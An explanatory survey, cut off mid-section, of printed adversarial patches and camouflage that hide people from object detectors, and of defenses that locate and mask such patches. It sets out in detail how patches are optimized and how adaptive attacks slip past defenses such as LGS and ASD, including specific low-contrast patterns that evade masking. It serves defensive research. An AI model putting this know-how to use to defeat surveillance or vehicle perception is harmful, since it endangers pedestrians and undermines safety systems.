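# Detecting and masking physical adversarial patches and camouflage

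## How printed patterns mislead object detectors, and what a detection-based defense does

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each person, car or animal it finds in a photograph, and gives the box a class name and a confidence score. Surveillance systems use detectors to find people, and self-driving cars use them to find pedestrians, traffic signs and other vehicles. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern of limited size, computed to make a detector fail when it is in view. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, built an early patch against person detectors, a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square that hid people from the detector when they held it in front of their body. A guard watching the same footage would still see a person carrying a colourful picture.

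Detection-based defenses search the image for a suspicious region and then mask, repaint or report it, with no guarantee of success. In adversarial training, engineers train the detector on attacked images until it resists them, without locating the patch. A certified defense carries a mathematical guarantee for patches within stated limits of size and number.

### What the attacker optimizes

A detector produces many more boxes than its user sees. YOLOv2, the network that Thys and colleagues attacked, reduces an image to a grid 32 times coarser and makes five predictions in every cell, so an image 416 pixels on a side yields 845 candidate boxes. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, one score per class, and an "objectness" score for the probability that the box contains any object. The software then discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold. An attacker can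 therefore hide a person by pushing the scores of the few candidates that cover the person below the threshold, without making the network classify the person as something else.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, but Thys and colleagues froze the weights and adjusted the pixels of the patch instead. They started from random pixels and pasted the patch onto every person in a batch of photographs. They then ran the detector, took the highest objectness score in each image, and worked backwards through the network to compute how a small change to each patch pixel would change that score. An optimizer shifted the pixels to lower the score, and they repeated the process. This is a "white-box" attack, meaning that it needs access to the network's weights. The finished patch did not transfer well to detectors of a very different design.

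Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, and before them Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, write the attacker's problem in nearly the same form:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(A(x,\delta,t)),y)\big]+\lambda L_{tv}(\delta)$$

Here δ is the patch, x a photograph, y its true labels and t a random transformation such as a rotation. A pastes the transformed patch into the photograph, f is the detector, and the loss L is typically the detector's remaining score for the object. E is the average over many photographs and transformations, so the solution is a single pattern that works on many people in many poses. The last term is the total variation of the patch, which grows when neighbouring pixels differ. For each pixel, Thys and colleagues take the differences from the next pixel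 down and the next pixel across, square both, add them and take the square root, then sum the results over the whole patch. The weight λ sets how strongly the optimization favours smooth colour transitions over noise. They also penalized colours that a printer cannot reproduce, using each pixel's distance to the nearest colour in a printable set.

They tested the result on photographs of pedestrians and measured recall, the share of people whom the detector still found. Recall without a patch was necessarily 100%, because they used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. A patch of random noise lowered it to 87.14%, and the optimized patch lowered it to 26.46%. The noise patch serves as a control, showing that covering part of a person lowered recall by about 13 points and that the computed pattern accounts for the other 60 or so. The choice of loss also mattered. A patch that attacked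 only the class score left recall at 77.58%, and one that attacked the product of class score and objectness came to resemble a teddy bear, another of the detector's classes.

### Printing, angle and light

Those figures come from patches pasted in digitally. Printing, the air and the camera all alter how a real patch looks, so the objective includes the random transformations. During optimization, Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, changed its scale, brightness and contrast, and added noise. A pattern that works only at one exact angle scores badly when averaged over these changes, so the optimization moves away from it. Researchers call this technique Expectation over Transformation.

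Adversarial patches can lose much of their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital patches lowered a detector's average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the file and the print. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that prints on standard paper were less saturated than the originals, and that a digital imitation of those prints did not reproduce how they behaved in front of a camera. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which tested printed decals on die-cast model vehicles seen from almost directly above, had too small a physical sample to establish a gap between digital and printed results.

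Distance also weakens the attack. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches from several distances and angles, and the detector's score for finding people rose from 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to 9 metres. Stronger light also helped the detector. Conditions change from frame to frame for a camera on a moving car, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) that a practical attack has to succeed in most frames, whereas fooling an image classifier can take only one. A digital test therefore tends to show the patch at its strongest. But a printed patch can be harder for some defenses to catch, because they recognize patches by their contrast and printing dulls the pattern.

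### Hiding an object, or inventing one

Zhao and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object that is there, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object of the attacker's choosing where there is only a patch. The objective changes little between the two, since for an appearing attack the optimizer raises the score of the chosen class instead of lowering the score of the real one. A pattern that looks like a stop sign from nearby may be a few blurred pixels at 25 metres, so Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another, one for short range and one for long. Across both kinds of attack, they report success rates of up to 92.4%, at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles up to 60 degrees to either side. A patch can also leave the bounding box in place and change only its label.

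In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) consider hiding attacks the more fundamental threat. A car that mistakes an oncoming vehicle for a pedestrian can still stop, but if it misses the vehicle entirely, nothing prompts it to stop. Hiding attacks are also harder to counter by masking. In an appearing attack, the patch itself is the false object, so masking it removes the error. But in a hiding attack the patch is usually on a real person, and a mask that spreads too far also covers the parts of the person that the detector needs to detect them.

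Attackers have also hidden objects with patches placed far away from them. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, attribute this to detectors' use of context. Each internal feature depends on a wide area of the image, so a small disturbed region can corrupt features well beyond its edges. For the same reason, removing that region can restore detection boxes elsewhere in the image.

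### Find the patch, cover it, run the detector

Most detection-based defenses follow that reasoning, in four steps.

1. Score each region of the image for how suspicious it looks. The score may come from pixel statistics, from the detector's internal responses, or from a separate network. In *Segment and Complete* a network estimates, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to a patch.
2. Apply a threshold. Pixels above it form the mask, M, a map of ones and zeros. *Segment and Complete* sets the threshold at 0.5, and then enlarges the mask to complete the square or other shape that the patch probably has.
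3. Fill or blur the masked pixels. Blacking them out amounts to computing x ⊙ (1 − M), which multiplies each masked pixel by zero and leaves the others as they were. Other defenses paint in plausible background.
4. Run the detector again, now on the altered image, and use those boxes.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes locating adversarial patterns and then masking or repainting them as a prevailing approach. The paper's own method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, is a recent example. It measures how sharply brightness varies at several scales, blurs the places where the variation exceeds a threshold, and passes the image to an adversarially trained detector.

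Most of the difficulty lies in the first two steps. A threshold set too high leaves part of the patch visible, and that part may still work, while one set too low produces a mask that also covers striped shirts, foliage or whole people. The filling seems to matter less, and Zheng and colleagues found plain black generally effective. Some detection-based defenses leave the image unaltered. Ji and colleagues trained YOLOv2 to detect patches as an additional object class, so that it draws one box around the patch and another around the person behind it.

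A system can also raise an alarm when it finds a patch and leave the image unchanged. DetectorGuard compares an ordinary detector's boxes with a second, more robust estimate of where objects are, and issues an alert when that estimate includes an object with no matching box. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) adds defensive patches to the image and uses them to detect attacks. Liu and colleagues note that the mask from *Segment and Complete* could also serve as an alarm signal. An alarm may be enough for a guarded building, because it reveals the intruder's presence, but a self-driving car also needs the missing box to steer safely around the object.

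### Detection-based and certified defenses

A detection-based defense relies on a single guess about where the patch is and fails if that guess is wrong. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a certified defense that doesn't need to locate the patch. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blacks out everything on one side of a line, runs an ordinary detector on the rest, and repeats this for both sides of every line. With 30 lines in each direction, that makes 120 masked images, plus the original. Wherever a single patch of reasonable size lies, some of the masks cover it completely, so the attacker has no influence on those images. The defense then merges duplicate boxes in a way that an attacker cannot exploit. For a labelled object and a stated patch size, a separate procedure checks every permitted patch position. If an adequate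 box survives at each one, no pattern can hide that object. This guarantee covers only the objects that pass the check, whose share of all objects is called "certified recall", and it requires only that the box cover part of the object. It is mainly for one patch at a time, because the number of masks to try rises steeply with each further patch. Certified defenses also exist for image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for example, computes a set of masks that provably covers every possible patch location.

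### How researchers keep score

A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough, usually at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box around a person is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 pixels out of a combined 6,000. Its IoU is 0.67, so it counts as correct. At 20 pixels too far, the IoU falls to 0.43 and the box counts as an error. Researchers also use IoU to measure how accurately a defense's mask covers a patch. However, the detector may still miss the person even when the mask is accurate, so Zheng and colleagues prefer to judge defenses by whether the detector finds the attacked object.

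Average precision (AP) is computed from a detector's boxes, ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages the precision over the levels of recall and runs from 0 to 100, with objects never found counting as zero. Attack success rate (ASR) is a coarser measure, the share of images in which the attack succeeds. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful in an image if no person box has both a confidence and an IoU above 0.5.

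In a hypothetical test, ten photographs each show one person wearing a patch. The patch hides six of the people from the detector. A defense recovers four of those six, but its mask also covers one person the detector had found despite the patch. This example is for a detector that draws no false boxes and no box at all for a person it misses.

| | People found | People missed | ASR | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
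| No patch | 10 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Patch, no defense | 4 | 6 | 60% | 40 |
| Patch and defense | 7 | 3 | 30% | 70 |

The defense recovered four people whom the patch had hidden but removed one whom the detector had found, for a net gain of three. Neither score in the last row distinguishes that person from the two whom the patch still hides. The usual way to expose such damage is to test the defense on images without a patch.

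False boxes can lower AP without changing ASR. If the defended detector also drew one false box, with a higher confidence than the seven correct ones, AP would drop from 70 to about 53 (averaging the precision at each correct box), while ASR would stay at 30%. Weak detections can also affect the two metrics differently. If the detector's confidence in a person drops from 0.9 to 0.3, a camera that ignores everything under 0.5 misses that person, yet the detection may still count almost fully towards AP. Definitions of ASR differ as well. *MAGIC* (2024) uses the percentage of patches that deceive the detector, so the single pattern in the example could score only 0 or 100.

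The discussion so far assumes that the attacker optimized the patch against the detector alone. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes it with knowledge of the defense. In the formula above, f then stands for the defense and the detector together, and the optimizer searches for a pattern that gets past both. If the defense looks for abrupt pixel changes, giving smoothness more weight in the loss can be enough to evade it. A hard threshold is more difficult to optimize against, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the mask unchanged and gives the optimizer no direction to follow. When Liu and colleagues attacked their own defense, they got around this by computing the gradients as though the threshold were not there.

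The clothing study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks matters. One defense held up against non-adaptive patches of every size they tried, but it no longer helped once they optimized the patch against it and made the patch's edges 1.5 times as long. A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the optimizer may have got stuck and missed a patch that works.

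## Finding patches by pixel gradients, entropy and frequency

The oldest detection-based defenses compute suspicion scores from the image alone. They need no access to the detector's weights or internal responses, so an operator can place them in front of any detector without retraining it. But they work only if optimized patterns differ from ordinary photographs in a particular way, such as having sharper changes in brightness or a wider mix of shades. Some ordinary scenes also have these properties, and an attacker who knows which statistic a defense measures can design a patch that keeps it low.

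### Sharp changes in brightness

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, worked from the observation that two early patch attacks on image classifiers concentrated fine-grained noise in one part of the picture. Their defense, LGS, measures at every pixel how steeply the brightness changes horizontally and vertically, and combines the two into a gradient magnitude:

$$\lVert\nabla x\rVert=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

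The method rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 across the image, giving a map g, and divides g into overlapping blocks 15 pixels on a side. It keeps the values in blocks that average above 0.1 and sets the other blocks to zero. It then darkens each pixel of the image x in proportion to its g value, computing x ⊙ (1 − λg) with λ set at 2.3 and λg capped at 1. A pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a g value of 0.3 falls to about 0.25, and any pixel with a g value above about 0.43 turns black.

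Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. A noise patch covering 2% of the picture lowered a classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and LGS brought it back to 70.90%. On photographs without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy by about 4.6 points. A gentler λ of 1.5 reduced that loss to 2.9 points, but it also reduced accuracy against a patch covering 4% of the picture from 69.37% to 55.67%.

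The loss on clean photographs comes from ordinary detail with steep gradients. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) show an image in which LGS removed edge lines and left a natural-looking patch in place. The rescaling also causes problems, because some pixel always scores 1, even in a clean picture, and one very sharp edge outside the patch lowers all the other scores, including the patch's.

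LGS also held up in its first adaptive test. Naseer and colleagues attacked it with gradients computed as though the smoothing step were absent, and the attack succeeded on 18% of 1,000 images, against 88% with no defense. Xiang and Mittal nevertheless class LGS among the defenses that fail against an attacker who knows how they work, and a later test on a person detector supports them. In their paper on Adversarial Spectrum Defense, Zhang and colleagues computed gradients directly through the smoothing step, and the detector's average precision was lower with LGS (24.76) than with no defense (36.99). LGS has this weakness because the total-variation penalty that patch attackers already use is essentially the pixel gradient LGS relies on, summed over the patch.

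### The mix of grey levels

Entropy measures how evenly the pixels in a window are distributed over the available grey levels. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of pixels at level k, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

A flat window has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window that uses all 256 grey levels equally has 8, however the pixels are arranged. Entropy and gradient scores therefore respond to different patterns. A black-and-white checkerboard has the steepest gradients possible but only 1 bit of entropy, while soft shading spread evenly over 64 grey levels has 6 bits and hardly any gradient.

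Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) combined entropy and pixel gradients in *Information Distribution Based Defense Against Physical Attacks on Object Detection*. Their defense, IDBD, slides a window across the image and marks high-entropy positions as suspicious. According to the clothing study by Zhang and colleagues, a second step then adds up the pixel gradients inside each window and uses the total as a filter. The processed image goes to the unmodified detector, and neither step needs training data. Zhou and colleagues report that mean average precision rose from 31.3 to 53.8 on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, and from 19.0 to 40.3 on Inria Person, a set of pedestrian photographs widely used in this research. Requiring both cues should avoid flagging a softly shaded wall, which lacks gradient, or a two-tone sign, which lacks entropy. Foliage and gravel have plenty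 of both, so they are still likely to cause false alarms. The ASD researchers rebuilt IDBD from its published description, and their version raised average precision only from 36.99 to 42.99 against an informed attacker.

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) built a fuller defense on entropy in *Jedi*. They found that crops of adversarial patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than 50×50-pixel crops of natural photographs. When they optimized a patch starting from a uniform colour, its entropy soon rose above that of natural images and came close to that of random noise. Their explanation is that a patch must pack a lot of information into a small area to fool a network on many different pictures.

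Jedi computes the entropy of a sliding window at each position and keeps the positions above a threshold:

$$\text{thr}=\mu_{clean}+(w_{tolerance}+w_{image})\,\sigma_{clean}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in a set of clean photographs. The operator sets the first weight according to the acceptable risk, and the second adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image. Tarchoun and colleagues adopted this formula after finding that no fixed threshold suited every image. Jing and colleagues object that it requires knowing the entropy of clean images and patches in advance. When they tested Jedi, they had to retune it for some patches.

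The surviving positions usually form fragments of a patch. Jedi discards scattered positions and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce a complete pattern from an imperfect copy. The autoencoder is small, with a single hidden layer of 100 units. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks with the positions, sizes and shapes they expected patches to have, so it completes fragments into similar shapes. Jedi then repairs the image by filling in the masked area from its boundary inwards. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of nearby pixels outside the mask, with weights that follow the direction of the local structure. *SpaNN* (2025) presents the procedure as an algorithm with a second threshold, on the autoencoder's output, and uses it to raise an alarm if the defended model's prediction changes after the repair.

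Edges are the most common natural source of high entropy, and removing scattered fragments filters out many of them. Streets and forests are harder because large parts of the picture have high entropy. In an indoor dataset with a controlled background, a patch lowered average precision from 91.47 to 39.60, and Jedi restored it to 88.21, recovering about 94% of the loss. On Inria's outdoor photographs, average precision fell from 53.22 to 12.17, and Jedi restored it to 28.03, recovering about 39%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this gap would be expected if busy backgrounds make patches harder to find by entropy.

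Tarchoun and colleagues also tried to make a patch that Jedi would overlook. Entropy has no usable gradient, so they paused the optimization at intervals and merged similar colours until the patch met an entropy limit. The resulting patches partly escaped detection, but their success rate against an image classifier fell from 64% to 8%. They concluded that effective patches may inherently need high entropy, but one failed search is weak support for that, particularly when it swaps colours one at a time. AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern for shirts and trousers, uses only four colours, which limits its entropy to 2 bits before folds and shadows add more shades. Yet in the ASD paper's simulations, it lowered an undefended detector's average precision to 0.32. AdvCaT covers a whole outfit, so it doesn't refute the conclusion for small patches, but it suggests that an attacker with more surface to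 print on can manage with fewer shades.

### Regions that do not match their surroundings

Jing and colleagues' defense, PAD, compares each region with the rest of the image instead of scoring it in isolation. It assumes that a patch's content is unrelated to the surrounding scene, and that its image quality differs because it came from another source. PAD produces a heat map for each assumption.

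The first map uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

PAD computes mutual information between a sliding window and the windows above, below, left and right of it, then averages the four results. If a patch is unrelated to its surroundings, these values should be low. Yet the later steps keep the highest values in the map, and none of the published formulas inverts the scale. A possible explanation is that small windows give poor estimates of mutual information. If no grey level repeats within either of two unrelated windows, each pair of corresponding pixel values occurs exactly once, and the formula returns its maximum, the logarithm of the number of pixels. It returns zero for two flat windows. In practice, the score may therefore respond to busy texture, much as entropy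 does.

The second map comes from JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail. Resaving an image at the same quality as its last save changes it little, but a region with a different compression history changes by a different amount. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and records the squared change at each pixel.

This cue works best on patches that researchers paste into a saved photograph. A printed patch passes through the same camera and compression as the rest of the scene, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in quality may weaken. In their digital tests, the compression map alone usually did better than the mutual-information map alone, for example 86.3 against 78.6 on one printable patch. Those tests therefore partly measure how well PAD detects pasting. PAD also worked on APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of real printed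 patches, where only 2.27% of attacks succeeded after the defense. However, the APRICOT patches are appearing attacks, which masking counters more easily than it counters hiding attacks.

PAD rescales both maps, averages them with equal weight and keeps the pixels above the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of the pixels pass in every image, whether or not it contains a patch. Two classical image-processing operations then remove isolated specks from the resulting mask and fill small holes. To obtain clean boundaries, PAD runs the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that divides a picture into regions without labeling them. PAD then blacks out every region that is more than half covered by the mask.

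On clean photographs the surviving pixels are mostly scattered, so the clean-up removes them. One detector's average precision fell only from 96.13 to 96.11. An ordinary poster or a printed picture on a shirt is more likely to cause a false alarm because, like a patch, it is unrelated to its surroundings and has clear boundaries. The percentile also limits how much of the image patches can occupy, although Jing and colleagues say that PAD has no such limit. If only a fifth of the pixels pass, they cannot cover half of a single region that fills more than two-fifths of the image, unless hole-filling adds enough pixels. A patterned vehicle photographed at close range could be that large.

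PAD is also slow. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image. In their clothing study, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to calculating mutual information, which has the square of entropy's computational complexity.

### Contrast at several scales

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) also measures local contrast, using several scales so that it can respond to broad shapes as well as fine noise. Zhang and colleagues compared optimized patterns with 16 random crops from pedestrian photographs and found stronger contrast in the patterns at the five finest of six scales. Sixteen crops is a small sample, and random crops will include plain walls and sky more often than patterned shirts, which a defense has to distinguish from attacks.

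ASD converts the image to grey, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and splits it into blocks of two by two pixels. It then applies the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces the four pixels of a block with one sum and three differences. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the differences are

$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

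A block's detail coefficients capture change from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. The block's score F is the square root of the sum of their squares. ASD then averages each score with those of the eight surrounding blocks and marks the position as adversarial if the average exceeds a threshold θ of 0.17. The examples below assume that the same block repeats in every direction, so averaging doesn't change the score.

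| Top row | Bottom row | D<sup>h</sup> | D<sup>v</sup> | D<sup>d</sup> | Score F | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.50, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | No |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The score is exactly twice the standard deviation of the four pixels. A threshold of 0.17 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 grey levels out of 256, sustained over a small neighbourhood. Gravel, leaves and striped shirts can reach this threshold. A single checkerboard block in a flat area falls below it, because averaging the block's score of 1 with eight zeros gives 0.11.

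Coarser patterns require further levels. In a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide, lined up with the blocks, every block is flat and scores zero. The transform also produces a sum for each block, A = ½(a + b + c + d), and ASD repeats the procedure on the smaller image that these sums form. The coarse checkerboard now appears as alternating values of 0 and 2, and its score is 2. Each round doubles brightness values in this way, so the threshold has to double as well:

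$$\theta_i=2^{\,i-1}\theta$$

With three levels, the thresholds are 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. ASD enlarges the masks from all levels to the size of the original image and takes their union, so the final mask includes every pixel that exceeds the threshold at any level. It then blurs the masked pixels with a Gaussian filter and leaves the rest unchanged.

A union of masks can grow too large. When a person is far away, the coarser levels respond to the outline of the body, and blurring can then remove the person along with the pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore make four versions of the image, one unmasked and the others with one, two and three levels of masking. They run the detector on all four and merge overlapping boxes. A person found in any version usually stays in the result, so false masks do much less harm. Merging raised average precision against a patch from 78.91 to 88.00 with three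 levels, and from 58.99 to 88.34 with five. It also increased the time per image on a desktop graphics card from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

ASD had little effect on detection in clean photographs. On Inria, average precision was 96.12 with ASD and 95.96 without it. On COCO, which covers many kinds of object, a stricter version of average precision fell from 0.374 to 0.349 with ASD. Zhang and colleagues consider false masks on patterned shirts a minor concern, since a detector rarely needs the shirt's texture to find the person.

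### The adversarially trained detector, and a gap in the argument

An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the contrast below it. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair ASD with a detector that other researchers had adversarially trained against faint noise. In that training, the attacker can change every pixel, but each by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. ASD is meant to remove strong patterns, and the detector is meant to resist weak ones.

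Zhang and colleagues support this division of labour with a proof that if no pixel changes by more than ε, then no detail coefficient at level i changes by more than 2<sup>i</sup>ε. The proof is sound, and the worst case at the first level is a pattern like the checkerboard. But they wrongly infer the converse from it, that a pattern with small coefficients must also involve small pixel changes and so falls within what the detector's training covers.

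Suppose someone replaces a dark jacket of brightness 0.2 with a plain one of brightness 0.7. Every pixel of the jacket changes by 0.5, about 16 times the bound used in training. But every block inside the new jacket is flat, so its detail coefficients are zero, and only blocks along the outline have nonzero ones. A straight horizontal or vertical edge enters the mask only if the brightness jumps by more than about 0.51, because averaging spreads one line of high scores over three. The change in brightness does appear in the sums left over after the last level, which record the average brightness of areas eight pixels wide, but ASD doesn't test those sums.

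A plain jacket is unlikely to hide anyone, since detectors are trained on photographs of people in plain clothes of every colour. The gap matters more for soft, broad patterns. If brightness rises steadily by s per pixel, the score at the third level is 16s, and the scores at finer levels are further below the threshold. A gradient from black to white over 24 pixels scores 0.67, just under the limit of 0.68, so soft blotches of that size could use the full range of brightness without being masked. Converting the image to grey can also remove colour contrast. A red and a green of equal brightness become the same grey, so a checkerboard made of them scores zero.

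The proof doesn't show whether such patterns can fool the trained detector. As empirical evidence, Zhang and colleagues also report that patterns optimized against the adversarially trained detector had higher contrast than ordinary image crops at all six scales, which may mean that weak patterns no longer suffice. But nothing in that optimization rewarded low contrast, so their adaptive attacks on ASD are a better test.

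### Three adaptive attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran three attacks designed to defeat ASD, each using a square patch in the style of Thys and colleagues. The target detector was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The "direct" attack computes gradients through both the blurring and the detector. The "loss" attack adds a penalty on the detail coefficients. The "range" attack limits the patch's brightness to values between 0.415 and 0.585.

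| Adaptive attack | AP with ASD alone | AP with ASD and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Loss | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Range | 58.78 | 92.71 |

Within the span of the range attack, no repeating block can score above the threshold at any level, so the mask misses the patch. The 58.78 shows how much a faint grey patch can harm an ordinary detector. Against the adversarially trained detector, the range attack became the weakest of the three, which supports the claim that the training covers low-contrast patches.

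The loss attack was the most effective against the combined defense. Its penalty applies to the grey image, so the optimizer could search for equal-brightness colour patterns and soft blotches. Average precision was still 88.00, which is some evidence that such patches are hard to find. However, none of the three attacks starts from such a pattern or restricts the search to them, and an optimizer without that guidance may produce a less effective patch.

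### Results by type of attack

Zhang and colleagues then tested ASD against two kinds of patch and two kinds of clothing pattern. The patches were AdvPatch, the square patch, and AdvTshirt, a larger one that deforms with a shirt. The clothing patterns were AdvTexture, which repeats over the whole garment, and AdvCaT, the four-colour camouflage. They simulated the clothing on rendered 3D figures. The attackers knew about the defense in every case.

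| Attack | No defense | ASD alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| AdvTexture | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| AdvCaT | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

How much each component contributes depends heavily on the attack. ASD provides nearly all of the protection against AdvTshirt. AdvTexture defeats either component alone, but the two together reach 70.08, far more than the sum of their separate gains. Camouflage is the hardest case for ASD, and most of the protection there comes from the adversarially trained detector. Zhang and colleagues point out that camouflage's few muted colours keep contrast low. The gap in the proof is another reason to expect ASD to struggle here, although the test does not separate the effect of low contrast from that of broad, soft shapes.

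The combination averaged 68.69 over these four attacks, while the best earlier defense averaged 46.96 with the same adversarially trained detector. Zhang and colleagues also report an average of 77.11 over six attacks. The two additional attacks make imperceptible pixel changes that cannot be printed, and adversarial training alone scored above 93 against both, so the four-attack average is the relevant one for physical patterns.

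ASD's advantage depends on the detector. On FCOS, which finds objects in a single pass, it averaged 56.23 but only 31.77 against AdvCaT. On YOLOv8 it averaged 57.81, and Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of 10.15 points over earlier defenses, but that is the lead over adversarial training alone. LGS, a defense from 2018, averaged 53.14 with the same adversarially trained detector, 4.67 points behind ASD, and it beat ASD against AdvCaT by 60.42 to 53.07. Without adversarial training, ASD raised the average precision of RF-DETR, a more recent type of detector, from 72.74 to 89.24 against AdvPatch.

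The wavelets contribute to the defence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two common transforms that describe frequencies across the whole image, average precision against AdvPatch was about 55.5, the same as for adversarial training alone. Those transforms show that an image contains strong fine detail but not where it is. The threshold of 0.17 is less well tested, because Zhang and colleagues chose it from results on AdvPatch, one of the attacks they then report scores on. Values between 0.15 and 0.20 did almost as well, while 0.05 lowered the score to 71.21.

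For a physical test, Zhang and colleagues used the pattern designers' own videos of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. Each pattern had six videos, filmed indoors and outdoors, and 32 frames from each video gave 192 images per pattern. The designers had optimized the clothes against an undefended detector, so this was not an adaptive attack.

| Defense | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
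|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 5.94 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 98.83 |
| Jedi | 80.36 | 92.85 |
| ASD alone | 85.94 | 18.95 |
| Adversarial training alone | 99.01 | 100.00 |
| ASD and adversarial training | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence for ASD, because the adversarially trained detector was already nearly perfect without it. ASD alone missed most people in the camouflage clothes, while LGS and Jedi found nearly all of them. But LGS had almost no effect on AdvTexture. Clothes optimized against a plain detector can evidently stop working after one kind of smoothing and still work after another, so a defense's success against them is poor evidence that it would stop clothes designed to evade it.

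## Finding patches through the detector's own responses

An attacker can keep a patch's contrast, colours and entropy ordinary, but the patch still has to change the network's output, so defenders can measure that effect too.

Suppose a network decides whether a picture contains a person by adding up evidence from 100 positions, and each ordinary position contributes +1. If a patch covers five positions, the other 95 still contribute +95, so the patch's positions must contribute −19 each, on average, to cancel them. Values that far out of line should be easy to spot. Real networks do more than add, so a patch may not leave a visible trace, but *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) similarly argues that a patch that imposes its label on any picture given to an image classifier needs a disproportionately large influence on the output.

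In the same sum, an attacker can avoid leaving a trace by using a pattern that covers 50 of the 100 positions, because −1 at each is then enough and is no more extreme than the surrounding values.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences a chosen output. The simplest version is a gradient:

$$M_j(x)=\frac{\partial F(x)_j}{\partial x}$$

Here x is the picture and F(x)<sub>j</sub> is the network's score for class j. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "toaster" score by 0.05, that pixel has a saliency of 5 for "toaster". LGS, a 2018 smoothing defense, also uses gradients, but Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that its gradients compare a pixel with its neighbours and don't involve the network. A picket fence, for example, has steep pixel gradients but may have almost no saliency.

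In an ordinary picture, many areas influence the output. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that in an attacked picture, the saliency often clusters densely around the patch. Hayes used this clustering in a 2018 defense called digital watermarking, which finds unusually dense regions of large gradients and masks them. The defense borrows from methods for removing watermarks from pictures. The masking lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 12%. Chiang and colleagues soon broke the defense with an attack that took it into account.

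The loss on clean pictures occurs because the mask can remove what the classifier most needs. For example, a classifier may recognize a dog mainly by its face, which makes the face salient, so the mask covers it. The survey also lists as a weakness that the intended object is sometimes highly active in the saliency map.

Several later defenses use a coarser map called Grad-CAM. Each layer of a convolutional network holds a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern responds at each position. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A<sup>k</sup> of a late layer and computes how much the score y of the chosen class would change with each value in them. It averages these gradients over the Z positions of each map to get a single weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

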